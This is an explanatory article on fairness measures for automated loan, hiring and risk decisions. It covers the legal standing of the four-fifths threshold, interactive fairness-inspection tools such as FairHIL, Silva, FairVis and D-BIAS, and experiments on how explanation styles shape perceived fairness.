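# Interactive tools that let people assess the fairness of algorithmic decisions

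## Fairness measures and the people asked to judge automated decisions

Banks, employers and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, who hears about a job and who counts as likely to reoffend. The models learn from records of past cases and can repeat any discrimination in them. In response, computer scientists have developed fairness measures, which are formulas that score how equally a model treats groups or individuals. They have also built fairness-evaluation tools, which are interfaces that let people inspect automated decisions and record judgements about their fairness. Many of these tools are for people with no training in AI, such as loan applicants, job seekers, loan officers and recruiters. Most are research prototypes that their makers have tried on loan, hiring or criminal-risk data but not in live decisions.

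### How a yes/no decision model works

Consider a lender that wants to predict whether an applicant will repay. The model uses features, which are pieces of information such as income, existing debts or missed payments. In logistic regression, one of the simplest common types of model, each feature has a weight, a number that says how strongly it pushes the decision and in which direction. The model multiplies each feature (x) by its weight (w) and adds the results to a fixed starting value (b):

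score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the starting value is 0.2, a steady job adds 1.2, each missed payment subtracts 0.9 and a long repayment term subtracts 0.1. An applicant with a steady job, one missed payment and a long term scores 0.4. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts that score into an estimated probability of repayment, here 0.60. The lender picks a cut-off, say 0.50, and the model approves everyone above it. A second missed payment would lower the score to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38, so the model would refuse the same applicant.

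A training program searches for the weights that best reproduce the outcomes in past data, so the weights reflect patterns in that data, whatever caused them. Deleting a protected attribute (a characteristic, such as gender or race, on which the law restricts unequal treatment) does not remove the problem, because other features can act as proxies for it. For example, a postcode may reveal a good deal about ethnicity.

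Many tools display the estimated probability as the model's confidence. An approval at 0.60 is a closer call than one at 0.95, but the figure is an estimate, and it is misleading if only 45 of every 100 applicants rated 0.60 repay. Some models, such as large collections of decision trees, have no single weight per feature, so the "importance" figures on a screen are approximations computed after the model is built.

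The model can approve someone who will not repay or refuse someone who would have. Raising the cut-off for approval produces fewer errors of the first kind and more of the second, which shifts harm from the lender to applicants. The lender finds out which loans go bad, but nobody observes which refused applicants would have repaid, because they leave no repayment record. Any measure that depends on who "would have repaid" therefore lacks this data for refused applicants.

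### Measures that compare groups

There is no shortage of formulas. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, count over 20 popular measures, while Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, put the number of proposals above fifty. Most of the group measures come from four simple rates, which anyone can calculate for each group once the decisions and the true outcomes are known:

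- s, the approval rate: approved applicants ÷ all applicants
- t, the approval rate among repayers: approved repayers ÷ all repayers
- f, the approval rate among non-repayers: approved non-repayers ÷ all non-repayers
- v, the repayment rate among the approved: approved repayers ÷ all approved applicants

Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, of whom 60 would repay in group A and 40 in group B. The model approves 90% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in both groups. It therefore approves 62 applicants in group A (54 repayers and 8 non-repayers) and 48 in group B (36 repayers and 12 non-repayers).

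| Measure | Requirement or formula | Group A and group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | s equal in both groups | 62% and 48% | Fails |
| Disparate impact ratio | s of B ÷ s of A | 48 ÷ 62 | 0.77 (parity is 1) |
| Equal opportunity | t equal in both groups | 90% and 90% | Holds |
| Equalized odds | t and f both equal | 90% and 90%; 20% and 20% | Holds |
| Outcome test | v equal in both groups | 87% and 75% | Fails |

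The same 110 approvals are therefore fair or unfair depending on the row. *Users' Needs in Interactive Bias Auditing Tools* (Lenders and Calders, 2023) distinguishes prediction bias from error bias. Prediction bias means that a model consistently favours some groups, for instance by giving more loans to men. Error bias means that it makes more mistakes about some groups than about others. The model in the example has prediction bias but, judged by its error rates among repayers and non-repayers, no error bias.

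Even the same measure can give different numbers in different tools. FairAware, a hiring dashboard built by Verheyden and colleagues, compares each group's rate with the average rate. The average here is 55%, so FairAware would show group B 7 points below average, while a direct comparison shows it 14 points below group A.

### Why no model can satisfy them all

The conflict in the table does not come from clumsy modelling. Write p for the share of a group that would repay. The approval rate of any group is then

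s = t·p + f·(1 − p)

If equalized odds holds, t and f are the same in both groups, so group A's approval rate minus group B's is (t − f) × (p of A − p of B). In the example, that is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, which is the 14-point gap. The gap closes only if the groups repay at the same rate, or if t equals f, which would mean that the model approves non-repayers at the same rate as repayers and is useless. The outcome test also conflicts with equalized odds when repayment rates differ. Since v = t·p / s, equal t and f with unequal p give unequal v, unless the model approves no non-repayers (or no repayers).

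One way to force demographic parity is to approve 14 more people in group B. Only 4 of its refused applicants would repay, so even a lender with perfect foresight would have to add 10 who would not. Group B would then have 100% of its repayers and 37% of its non-repayers approved, against 90% and 20% in group A, so equalized odds would no longer hold. Another way is to cut group A to 48 approvals, which means refusing all 8 of its approved non-repayers and 6 people who would have repaid.

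Each option disadvantages someone, and arithmetic can't determine who that should be. A repayer in group B has reason to like equalized odds, which gives her the same 90% chance of approval as a repayer in group A. A lender may care most about the outcome test, since a quarter of its approved borrowers in group B default. Someone who thinks group B repays less often because of past exclusion from good jobs and cheap credit may deny that repayment rates are a neutral standard, and so prefer demographic parity. Verheyden and colleagues accordingly treat the choice of measure as a value judgement that depends on the setting.

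Choosing which groups to compare is a second judgement of the same type. A model can treat women and men alike, and Black and white applicants alike, while treating Black women badly. Luo and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to apply the group measures to combinations of attributes, but they note that the number of combinations grows quickly and some contain too few people to measure anything.

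### Measures that compare individuals

Group averages say little about whether a particular applicant got the same treatment as someone much like her. Consistency measures how often similar people receive the same decision. For each person, a program finds the k most similar others (k might be 5) and records what share of them got the same decision as that person. The average over everyone is the consistency score:

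consistency = (1/n) × Σ (share of person i's k nearest neighbours with the same decision as i)

If four of an applicant's five nearest neighbours received the same decision, she contributes 0.8 to the score. The score depends on how similarity is defined. If it includes postcode and the two groups live in different areas, each person's nearest neighbours will mostly belong to their own group, and a model that rejects everyone from one area can score very well.

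Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision stay the same if the person had belonged to another group. For a person with features x, the version that tools usually test is

decision(x, group A) = decision(x, group B)

FairAware, for example, reports the proportion of candidates whose result would change if the program flipped the recorded attribute, such as female to male. This test is weaker than the full definition because it changes only that attribute, whereas a woman's employment history might also have been different had she been a man. A model that never receives gender as an input always passes, however heavily it relies on proxies for gender. The full definition requires a causal account of which features would have differed with group membership, and such accounts are contestable.

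### The 0.8 threshold and its legal standing

In papers on fairness tools, the lowest acceptable disparate impact ratio is usually 0.8. Luo and colleagues call this a pivotal threshold "according to US law", at or above which a system counts as fair enough, and Verheyden and colleagues write that values below it are typically flagged as discrimination. Both descriptions go further than the legal source supports.

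The four-fifths threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the codified text (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024), enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. Even when there is evidence of adverse impact, an employer may keep the procedure if it can show that the procedure is valid for the job.

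The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) states that the four-fifths rule of thumb is "not intended as a legal definition" and describes it as a practical way to keep enforcement staff focused on serious discrepancies. Its worked example has hiring rates of 60% for white applicants, 51% for Black applicants, 48% for Hispanic applicants and 45% for American Indian applicants. The ratios to the highest rate are 85%, 80% and 75%, and only the last is below 80% and so indicates adverse impact. The lender above, at 0.77, would also fall below the threshold, though two more approvals in group B would raise its ratio to at least 0.8. The guidelines concern employment, so a loan study that adopts 0.8 is borrowing a convention from another field.

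Even within employment, the federal government is now moving away from the guidelines. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects regardless of an employer's likely intent, though it acknowledged that they remained in effect. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the federal personnel office dropped them from its rules effective 31 July. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned a final rule rescinding its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes the latest step on record, in which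 the rescission was sent to the White House for review.

Rescission would not end liability for disparate impact. The National Law Review explains that this liability is written into Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute, and that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. Rescission would remove the federal guidance that gives the 0.8 figure its authority. Users of a dashboard that turns a bar red at 0.79 should know that it is applying a screening convention.

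### Fair results, fair procedures and the feeling of fairness

All the group measures above concern outcome fairness (whether results are distributed fairly), not procedural fairness (whether the process for reaching them is fair). Two lenders could both approve 62 people in group A and 48 in group B, one by weighing missed payments and the other by weighing postcodes. Every group measure that depends only on approval rates would be the same for both, but many applicants would object only to the second lender. Applicants might also ask whether the data about them was correct and whether they could contest the result, neither of which approval rates show.

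Perceived fairness is how fair people say a decision or system is, often on a numbered scale. It can be higher or lower than a fairness measure would suggest. One reason is that a refused applicant in group B sees only one refusal, which may look just like a refusal in group A. The 14-point gap appears only across the 200 cases. Someone who gives a low rating to a decision that scores well on some measure has not necessarily made a mistake, since she may be applying another standard. Mistakes are easier to establish when the question has a factual answer, such as which group has the lowest approval rate.

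### Who gets to judge

Developers usually make the choices described so far. They know the model, but rarely know the field it is used in or what it is like to be refused. Domain experts, such as loan officers and recruiters, know the field but not AI, and can say whether a feature is a sensible reason to refuse someone. Decision subjects, the people the system makes decisions about, know how a wrong refusal affects them. These groups can want different things. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work on loans in which data scientists preferred group measures while domain experts focused on individual fairness.

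European law gives the last two groups a limited role. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such systems effectively, which includes interpreting the output, guarding against over-reliance on it and overriding it. Article 86 gives people significantly and adversely affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article prescribes a fairness measure or has decision subjects rate anything. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. The original date therefore needs checking against the amended text.

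The best-known software for measuring fairness is made for developers. Luo and colleagues list IBM's AI Fairness 360, Microsoft's Fairlearn and Google's What-If Tool among the resources for AI experts. Lenders and Calders note that the first two are libraries for the programming language Python, so most recruiters cannot use them. The What-If Tool has a graphical interface, but users still need access to a model and its data, and must know enough of the terminology to decide what to compare.

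Tools that require no programming can still be hard for non-experts to use. Lenders and Calders describe Aequitas, a web application that reports which groups in an uploaded dataset fail which fairness measures. It helps users choose a measure with a "fairness tree", a flowchart with questions about whether they care about representation or errors, and whether the intervention is punitive or assistive. A loan officer or an applicant could answer these questions, perhaps better than a programmer could, but the branches end in technical labels such as "False Omission Rate Parity". An outsider may not even get that far, because auditors often have no data on the gender or race of the people a system has judged, and they cannot calculate any of the group measures without it.

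## Screens for inspecting a model and its individual decisions

FairHIL is a prototype screen designed for loan officers who cannot program and do not know what "False Omission Rate Parity" means, as well as for the data scientists who build a bank's models. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022) describe how they designed it with staff of an Italian bank.

### What the bank's staff asked for

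The researchers held two online workshops with six loan officers and two with six data scientists, in September and November 2020. Each lasted two hours. In the first round, both groups received 1,000 real, anonymised loan applications with 26 features and the bank's decision on each. They looked for unfairness in whatever way they liked, while a researcher drew charts on request.

Both groups thought that an AI system should not use gender or citizenship to decide on loans. They agreed less about what the data showed. One loan officer noticed that the bank had rejected about 40% of non-national applicants and 30% of nationals, and called the gap "not so small". Another saw "nothing unusual" in the same feature, because nationals usually earn more. Age was also contentious, because young applicants often have no credit history and a long repayment term can make an older applicant look risky.

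Loan officers mostly wanted to know whether a particular applicant could afford the loan. Data scientists were wary of judging individual cases, and one asked how anyone could assess whether two people are similar.

The researchers also showed both groups some draft charts. Participants could not follow Sankey diagrams, in which bands of varying width connect the values of one feature to those of another. A plot of similar applications also puzzled them, because they did not know how the program had calculated similarity. Participants responded much better to a causal graph, which draws features as boxes and joins them with arrows from cause to effect. One loan officer immediately asked whether they could remove gender from it.

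The researchers drew up 37 requirements from this work. Data scientists and loan officers both wanted 25 of them, and only the data scientists wanted another 10. Only the loan officers wanted the last two, which were a way to tell data scientists that a feature should not be used and a way to change an applicant's details and see whether the decision changes. FairHIL lets users mark a feature as unfair, but it does not let them test changes to an applicant's details.

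### The seven components

In a short set-up, users load the data and choose the target, the column the model learns to predict (here, whether the bank accepted or rejected the application). They also mark the sensitive features, those for which they would find unequal treatment suspect. The main screen has one tab for the bank's past decisions and another for the model's predictions.

| Component | Data and calculation | What the user sees |
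|---|---|---|
| Choice of measures | Decisions by group; data scientists choose among five measures, loan officers get only the demographic parity gap | A score for each feature |
| System overview | A count of all applications and of accepted ones | The total, and a pie slice for the acceptance rate |
| Causal graph | An algorithm searches the features and the target for links | Boxes and arrows, with thicker arrows for stronger links and gold boxes for sensitive features |
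| Feature details | Accepted and rejected applications for each value of a feature | A table of acceptance rates; for an arrow, stacked bars showing how two features overlap |
| Feature combinations | The acceptance rate of people who share values on up to three features | Cards, with the lowest rate first |
| Data table | The raw applications; in the model tab, also feature weights | Rows to sort and filter, coloured by result |
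| Comparison of applications | The correlation between one application and every other | A scatter plot, then two applications side by side |

All of these displays can mislead because the model's target is the bank's own past decision, not repayment. This changes what some measures mean. Equal opportunity, which a data scientist can select in the model tab, compares approval rates among people whom the bank approved before, so a model that perfectly copied a prejudiced loan officer would get a perfect score.

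In the second workshop, a data scientist could not tell whether the accepted and rejected figures in the overview described the model or the original decisions. Separate tabs help, but they look very similar.

In the causal graph, the size of a box shows how many arrows leave it, so a large box may have little effect on the decision. In the model tab, a stronger colour means a larger weight, whether that weight helps or hurts the applicant.

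The feature details can exaggerate small differences. For a feature such as age, the program sorts people into bins, with the number of bins based on the square root of the number of records. For 1,000 applications, the usual form of that rule gives 32 bins of about 31 people each, so three decisions can change a bin's acceptance rate by about ten percentage points. The cards for feature combinations make this worse by listing the lowest rates first, so a group of three people with no approvals would appear above a group of 100 with 30 approvals. Nakao and colleagues suggest a filter for minimum group size.

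In the data table, the length of a red or blue bar shows a feature's weight, and the depth of its colour shows the weight multiplied by the applicant's value (the w × x term in the logistic regression score). A feature with a long, pale bar therefore has a large weight but had little effect on this applicant's score.

The comparison plot ranks applications by the Pearson correlation coefficient, which measures whether two lists of numbers rise and fall together, not whether the numbers are close. An applicant whose income, loan amount and monthly payment were all double another's would count as perfectly similar on those three figures. An officer who cares about affordability might accept that, but few people would expect it from the word "similar".

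### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose a loan officer wants to investigate the gap in acceptance rates between nationals and non-nationals. She marks citizenship as sensitive during set-up, and its box in the graph turns gold. The bars inside the box show acceptance rates of 70% and 60%. The disparate impact ratio is 0.86, above the conventional threshold of 0.8, but FairHIL does not show loan officers that measure.

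She hovers over the box and sees an arrow from citizenship to monthly income and another from income to the result, which fits her colleague's explanation that nationals earn more. To check it, she combines citizenship with income. If nationals and non-nationals with the same income had similar acceptance rates, income could explain the gap. If the gap persists among people with middle incomes, she can click on that income band to see only those applications in the data table.

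She then selects a rejected application from a non-national. The plot puts the applications most similar to it at the top, with accepted and rejected ones in separate columns. She clicks on the highest accepted one, which came from a national, and the program lists the details of both applications, starting with the values that differ most.

A loan officer in the evaluation made this kind of comparison, saw that the rejected applicant had asked for a much larger loan, and concluded that the amount was probably the reason. It may have been, but if two applicants differ in both loan amount and citizenship, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. The what-if function that the officers had requested would help, because an officer could change only the applicant's citizenship. However, this is the usual test of counterfactual fairness, and it misses other attributes that act as proxies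 for citizenship.

### What the bank's staff made of it

Nakao and colleagues tested FairHIL with eight loan officers and nine data scientists in individual one-hour sessions. Participants thought aloud while using the prototype, and a researcher asked about each component. The counts below are of people who said they would use something or mentioned it as useful.

| Component or display | Loan officers (of 8) | Data scientists (of 9) |
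|---|---|---|
| Highlighted sensitive features | 6 | 9 |
| Highlighted strong relationships | 7 | 8 |
| Feature combinations | 7 | 9 |
| Comparison of applications | 6 | 9 |
| Importance of features in the model | 6 | 9 |
| Feature weights for one application | 5 | 7 |
| Prediction confidence | 3 | 4 |
| Builder for custom measures | 4 | 7 |

All 17 participants also appreciated access to the raw data. This surprised the researchers, because the data scientists in the workshops had shown little interest in individual cases. In the questionnaires, the two groups rated the prototype about equally useful, and both reported fairly high mental demand. These reactions are encouraging, but they do not show which components people would open without being asked about them.

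Five of the eight loan officers had trouble with the term "target", and four had trouble with "sensitive feature". They often took both to mean any feature that mattered to the decision. Nakao and colleagues call their explanations "mainly successful", which seems too favourable because half the officers misunderstood a term they needed for the set-up. Such an officer might mark income as sensitive because it matters so much to the decision. The screen would then show income in gold and draw attention to the gap between rich and poor applicants as though it were comparable to a gap between men and women.

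The study did not measure task success, on the grounds that fairness is subjective. That justifies not marking people's verdicts on the bank as right or wrong, but participants could still have been tested on factual questions, such as which combination of features has the lowest acceptance rate or whether an arrow runs from age to income. One officer decided from the graph that age mattered more than gender or citizenship, and said it was "like a confirmation" of his experience. Without a test, nobody knows whether he read the graph correctly or saw in it what he expected.

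### Silva, FairVis and D-BIAS

Before FairHIL, researchers had built visual tools for inspecting models, mostly for people with some technical training. One of these, Silva (2020), also centres on a causal graph. Users choose a set of features, mark some as sensitive, and see five fairness measures for each of three types of model. Unlike FairHIL's designers, Yan, Gu and colleagues tested whether people using Silva reached the right answer.

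The 30 participants in the Silva study were students, half of whom knew some machine learning. Each used Silva on one dataset and IBM's AI Fairness 360 on another, then reported any bias they had found. One dataset contained census records on income, in which the researchers treated race and gender bias as established. The other covered graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, a famous case of a misleading average. *D-BIAS* (Ghai and Mueller, 2022) gives the admission rates as 44% for men and 30% for women. But women had applied more often to competitive departments, and researchers who accounted for this found a small bias in women's favour. A graph with arrows from gender to department and from department to admission makes that explanation easy to see, but the user must still decide whether it makes the outcome fair.

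Yan and colleagues scored the answers with an F-score, which is high only if people find most of the real biases and report few false ones. Participants averaged 0.63 with Silva and 0.35 with AI Fairness 360, a statistically significant difference. Novices did about as well as skilled participants. This study is the best evidence that a tool with a causal graph helps people find bias, but the two tools differ in much more than the graph. For example, Silva also lets users build and compare their own sets of features. Any of these differences could have produced the gain.

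FairVis is a tool for examining subgroups. Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues (2019) illustrate the need for it with an invented model that is 67% to 72% accurate for every group defined by a single feature, but only 40% accurate for one group defined by two. Finding such groups by hand is slow because even five features with four values each yield 3,124 possible groups, counting every combination of one or more features.

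FairHIL's users have to pick the combinations themselves. FairVis's users can do that too, but the program also suggests groups. It clusters similar people, identifies the features that characterise each cluster, and lists the clusters with the worst scores first. It can also find groups that resemble a chosen one, so that users can see which difference between them accompanies the drop in performance. An automatic search through thousands of groups will find some that score badly by chance.

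Suggestions may also make people less curious. *Understanding User Sensemaking in Machine Learning Fairness* (Gu, Yan and Rzeszotarski, 2021) found that exploratory tools led people to form and test hypotheses. People given recommendations quickly got answers that satisfied them, but saw less of the information.

D-BIAS, by Ghai and Mueller, grants the wish of the loan officer who wanted to remove gender from the graph. Users first correct the arrows, and then delete or weaken those they consider unfair. The program generates a new dataset to match. For a feature y with a cause x, it calculates

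y = α·β·x + (1 − α)·β·r + (other causes and a constant)

Here β is the strength of the arrow, r is a random value drawn from a distribution like that of x, and α is the user's setting. Weakening the arrow by 35% sets α to 0.65, and deleting it sets α to 0, which replaces the person's real value with a random one. The program then rescales the results so that each feature roughly keeps its original distribution.

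Ghai and Mueller applied this to 3,000 of the census records. They deleted the arrows from gender to marital status, type of employer and working hours, but kept the one from hours to income because they considered it fair. The share of women with incomes above $50,000 rose from 12% to 21%, and the gap between men and women fell from 19 points to 6. A model trained on the new data was 75% accurate, against 82% for one trained on the original data without the gender column. This drop in accuracy is larger than the "small loss" reported in the paper's abstract, and the new records no longer describe real people. The same controls can also widen the gap, which grew to 37 points when Ghai and Mueller doubled the strength of two arrows on the path from gender to income.

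Eight graduate students and two software engineers tested D-BIAS, but no recruiters or loan officers did. The participants trusted it more than an automatic tool that the researchers had set up to give equally good results, and felt they understood it better, but they found it harder to use.

### Where the arrows come from

An algorithm infers the first version of these graphs from the data. D-BIAS uses the PC algorithm, which starts with a line between every pair of features. It removes a line if the two features are statistically independent, or if they become independent once it holds other features constant. For example, if citizenship and loan decisions are related overall but unrelated among people with the same income, the algorithm removes the line between them. It then applies a set of rules to turn as many of the remaining lines as it can into arrows.

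Every step uses correlations, which often fit more than one causal story. If citizenship affects income and income affects the loan decision, the data can show the same correlations as if both arrows were reversed. People can rule out the reversed version because they know that a loan decision doesn't change an applicant's citizenship, but the algorithm works only from the data. In the census data, it drew an arrow from marital status to gender, which Ghai and Mueller reversed by hand. They also had to choose a direction for seven other lines that the algorithm had left without one.

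A missing common cause can also create a false link. Ghai and Mueller built an artificial hiring dataset in which scholastic aptitude affected both school grades and scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and then removed aptitude from the data. The algorithm linked grades directly to SAT scores, although neither caused the other. How people come to be included in a dataset can have the same effect. In criminal records from Broward County, Florida, white defendants were older on average than Black defendants, and the algorithm linked age to race.

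Missing arrows deserve as much suspicion. The algorithm leaves out an arrow whenever the evidence for a relationship falls below a threshold, which may well happen to a real relationship in a small dataset. A loan officer who sees no arrow from gender to the decision could easily take this as proof that gender plays no part.

Nakao and colleagues say that domain experts should validate the graph after the algorithm has produced it. The graph is praised for being easy to read, but someone who finds it obvious has little reason to question it. The hiring dashboard FairAware shows the graph under the title "Causal Analysis", although Verheyden and colleagues describe its edges as correlations.

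### Are causal graphs intuitive?

Nakao and colleagues report that all of FairHIL's users found the causal graph very intuitive. Silva's participants also liked theirs, rating it 1.1 on a scale from −2 to 2, but Yan and colleagues warn that novices can find such graphs hard to understand. All ten D-BIAS users completed five assigned tasks with the tool. However, participants in these studies had a tutorial or a researcher to guide them, and most were students or bank staff with a master's degree or higher.

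People who worked alone used the graphs much less. Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, gave 58 members of the public a loan tool with components based on FairHIL's and asked them to rate decisions as fair or unfair. About a quarter clicked on anything in the causal graph, and about a third used the plot to look at similar applications. More than half opened the feature combinations, which the tool showed only for groups of at least ten applications.

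People may have skipped the graph for reasons other than confusion, since it was in a separate tab, they had 20 minutes, and they could rate a decision without it. FairAware offers a stricter test, because its graph was there to help with one of the tasks, finding which other attributes might have influenced a bias. Ten of 70 participants used the graph for that task, and 16 named it the least helpful part of the dashboard. Of the seven who named it the most helpful part, only two had used it for the task, and two others could not interpret it correctly. Five people who complained that the graph was hard to read had read it correctly.

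Many people can follow a causal graph when someone introduces it and gives them a reason to look, but few seek it out on their own, so "intuitive" is too strong a word for it. Liking the graph is also a poor sign of understanding it. Taka and colleagues left both the graph and the similarity plot out of the simpler screen they built for their next study.

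## How different explanations of a decision change fairness ratings

Interfaces like FairHIL suit a loan officer who has an hour to explore a model, but a refused applicant is more likely to get a few sentences about her own case. The lender chooses what this explanation includes, and researchers have run experiments on whether that choice changes how fair people think the decision is.

### Four ways to explain one refusal

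The lender's model in the earlier example adds 1.2 for a steady job and subtracts 0.9 for each missed payment and 0.1 for a long repayment term. Rosa has a steady job and two missed payments, and wants a long term. The model estimates her chance of repayment at 38%, below the 50% cut-off, so the lender refuses her the loan.

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, reviewed technical and legal proposals for explaining such decisions. They looked for explanations that could satisfy the EU's data protection law, which requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", and condensed the proposals into four styles. Rosa might read any of these:

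| Style | What Rosa would read | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of each feature | "Steady job: +1.2. Two missed payments: −1.8. Long repayment term: −0.1." | Local here; global if it lists the model's weights |
| Statistics of similar groups | "We refuse 45% of applicants aged 25 to 34 and 30% of applicants with a steady job." | Global |
| Change that would flip the decision | "With one missed payment instead of two, you would have got the loan." | Local |
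| Most similar past case | "A past borrower with a steady job, two missed payments and a long term did not repay." | Local |

Binns and colleagues call these input influence, demographic, sensitivity and case-based explanations. Other papers often call the flip style "counterfactual".

A global explanation describes how the whole model works, while a local one gives the reasons for a particular outcome. An influence explanation can be either. The −1.8 is local because it is a weight multiplied by Rosa's two missed payments. The weights themselves (+1.2, −0.9 and −0.1) are global, and every applicant would see the same list. Binns and colleagues used influence to explain a single decision, whereas *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) treated it as global. The two studies' results for "input influence" therefore concern different information.

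Every sentence in the table could be true and still mislead Rosa. The group statistics include age, which this model does not use, so she might wrongly conclude that the lender refused her for being young. The past case might make her think the model looked up a similar borrower and copied the result, which a logistic regression does not do. If the 38% estimate is right, 38 of every 100 borrowers like Rosa repay, so the most similar record could easily belong to someone who repaid. The influence figures show that the missed payments hurt her most, but not whether one fewer would have changed the decision. The flip explanation does show this, though she cannot undo a missed payment. In a model with more features, many different changes would flip the decision, and someone has to choose which to show.

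### How questionnaires measure perceived fairness

Participants in these experiments usually read a short account of a decision and then rate their agreement with several statements on a five- or seven-point Likert scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Many of the statements come from psychologists who studied how people react to decisions by courts and employers.

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) explains that research divides perceived fairness into up to four parts: outcome, procedural, informational and interpersonal fairness. Informational fairness concerns whether people received an adequate explanation, and interpersonal fairness concerns whether the decision-maker treated them with respect.

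Binns and colleagues used five statements to ask participants whether they agreed with the decision, whether they understood the process, whether the factors were appropriate, whether the process was fair, and whether the person deserved the outcome. The statement about agreement came first because people in early tests had treated the other statements as another way of asking whether they agreed, and the researchers wanted to give them a separate place to say so. The researchers left out interpersonal fairness because the standard questions made little sense for a computer, although one participant in the laboratory later called the system "rude".

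Other researchers ask several questions about each part of fairness and average the answers. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021) uses five statements on procedural fairness, including that the procedures are free of bias and uphold ethical standards. It uses another five on informational fairness, including that the system explains its procedures thoroughly and that the participant received enough information to judge them. The researchers checked each set with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is high when people answer related statements in similar ways, and every set scored above 0.8. A high alpha does not show that the statements measure what they are meant to measure.

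A rise in informational fairness is easy to misread because the statements that measure it are about the explanation. Adding an explanation should therefore raise the score almost by definition, and a lender that explained in detail its policy of refusing women could score high on most of the statements. Of all these measures, procedural and overall ratings come closest to what most people mean when they ask whether a decision was fair.

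Fairness ratings can also depend on who gives them. Most of the studies below recruited people online, and in some the average age was about 25. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that this research has concentrated on Western countries. They wrote a bilingual survey for university students in Bangladesh, with scenarios about services such as ride-sharing apps and beauty filters instead of loans.

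### One style at a time, or four side by side

Binns and colleagues wrote fictional cases in five settings: a personal loan, a promotion at work, car insurance priced with a sensor in the car, an overbooked flight, and a bank account frozen on suspicion of money laundering. They made every case end badly for the person concerned because people are most likely to want an explanation when a decision goes against them. They also made up the explanations, without using a real model.

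In the first study, 19 people in a small British city worked through 15 cases each while thinking aloud. Many objected to statistical prediction itself, however it was explained. One complained that it was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage". Participants also objected to explanations based on past cases, saying that one person's failure is a poor guide to what another will do. They liked explanations that suggested a way to get a better result, as flip explanations often did. One participant said "That gives you nothing" about group statistics, which were little help with this.

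The second study put 325 people into five groups of 65. Each group saw 12 cases, either with the same style of explanation every time or with none. The researchers left out the overbooked flight cases because almost everyone in the laboratory had thought them very unfair. Style made little difference to the ratings, except for the fairness of the process in the loan cases (p = 0.046) and whether the factors were appropriate (p = 0.001). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if style really had no effect, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. Because the study tested several statements and settings, the 0.046 result could easily be chance, but the 0.001 result is less likely to be.

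In the third study, 65 people read about someone whom four lenders or four insurers had turned down, each explaining its decision in one of the four styles. Style now affected ratings of the process and of the factors in both settings, and in the loan cases it also affected whether people thought the outcome was deserved. Past-case explanations got the lowest ratings, consistently below those of flip explanations.

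Binns and colleagues suggest that people who see one style of explanation repeatedly get used to it and attend to the details of the case instead. That is plausible, but each explanation in the third study came from a different company, so participants may also have reasonably taken it as evidence of how that company makes decisions. A lender that appears to judge Rosa by one past borrower does seem cruder than one with a clear limit on missed payments.

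A designer who tests a new tool by showing people four draft explanations side by side will probably find a clear favourite, but users who see only one may react much the same to any of them. Side-by-side results are more relevant to people who apply to several lenders and can compare what each one tells them.

In the online studies, understanding a process was also only loosely related to thinking it fair. The two had a correlation of 0.40, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and many people evidently felt they understood a decision but still thought it unfair. By comparison, ratings of the process and of whether the outcome was deserved had a correlation of 0.69.

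### Explanations of a model that uses race

The explanations in those studies were fictional, so they could not reveal a fault in a real model. Dodge and colleagues tested whether some styles of explanation reveal such faults better than others. They asked 160 crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, to judge predictions about whether criminal defendants would reoffend, made by a model that used race as a feature.

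The researchers paired each of the four styles with two versions of the model, one trained on the raw data and the other on data processed to reduce bias. Each participant read six cases with explanations and rated their fairness from 1 to 7.

A model of this kind can be unfair in general, because it uses race in every prediction, and unfair in a particular case, because race changes the result. A global list of influences shows the general problem, but it is the same for every defendant, so it cannot show whose prediction depended on race. When a flip explanation shows that a defendant's prediction would have been different had the defendant been white, the reader learns that this case fails the usual test of counterfactual fairness.

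Consistent with this reasoning, local explanations exposed case-specific unfairness better than global ones. However, flip explanations, which showed people that race had made the difference in a decision, lowered fairness ratings only among those who already objected to the use of race. An average rating conceals this split. If half of a tool's users object to the use of race and half do not, a moderate drop in the average may reflect a large drop in one half and none in the other.

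The statistical evidence is weaker than this account might suggest. The argument depends on an interaction, meaning that the effect of an explanation varies with something else, such as the model it describes. In the first analysis, the key interaction was not significant (p = 0.66). It became significant (p = 0.03) only after the researchers added participants' prior attitudes, and several of the more specific contrasts were only marginally significant.

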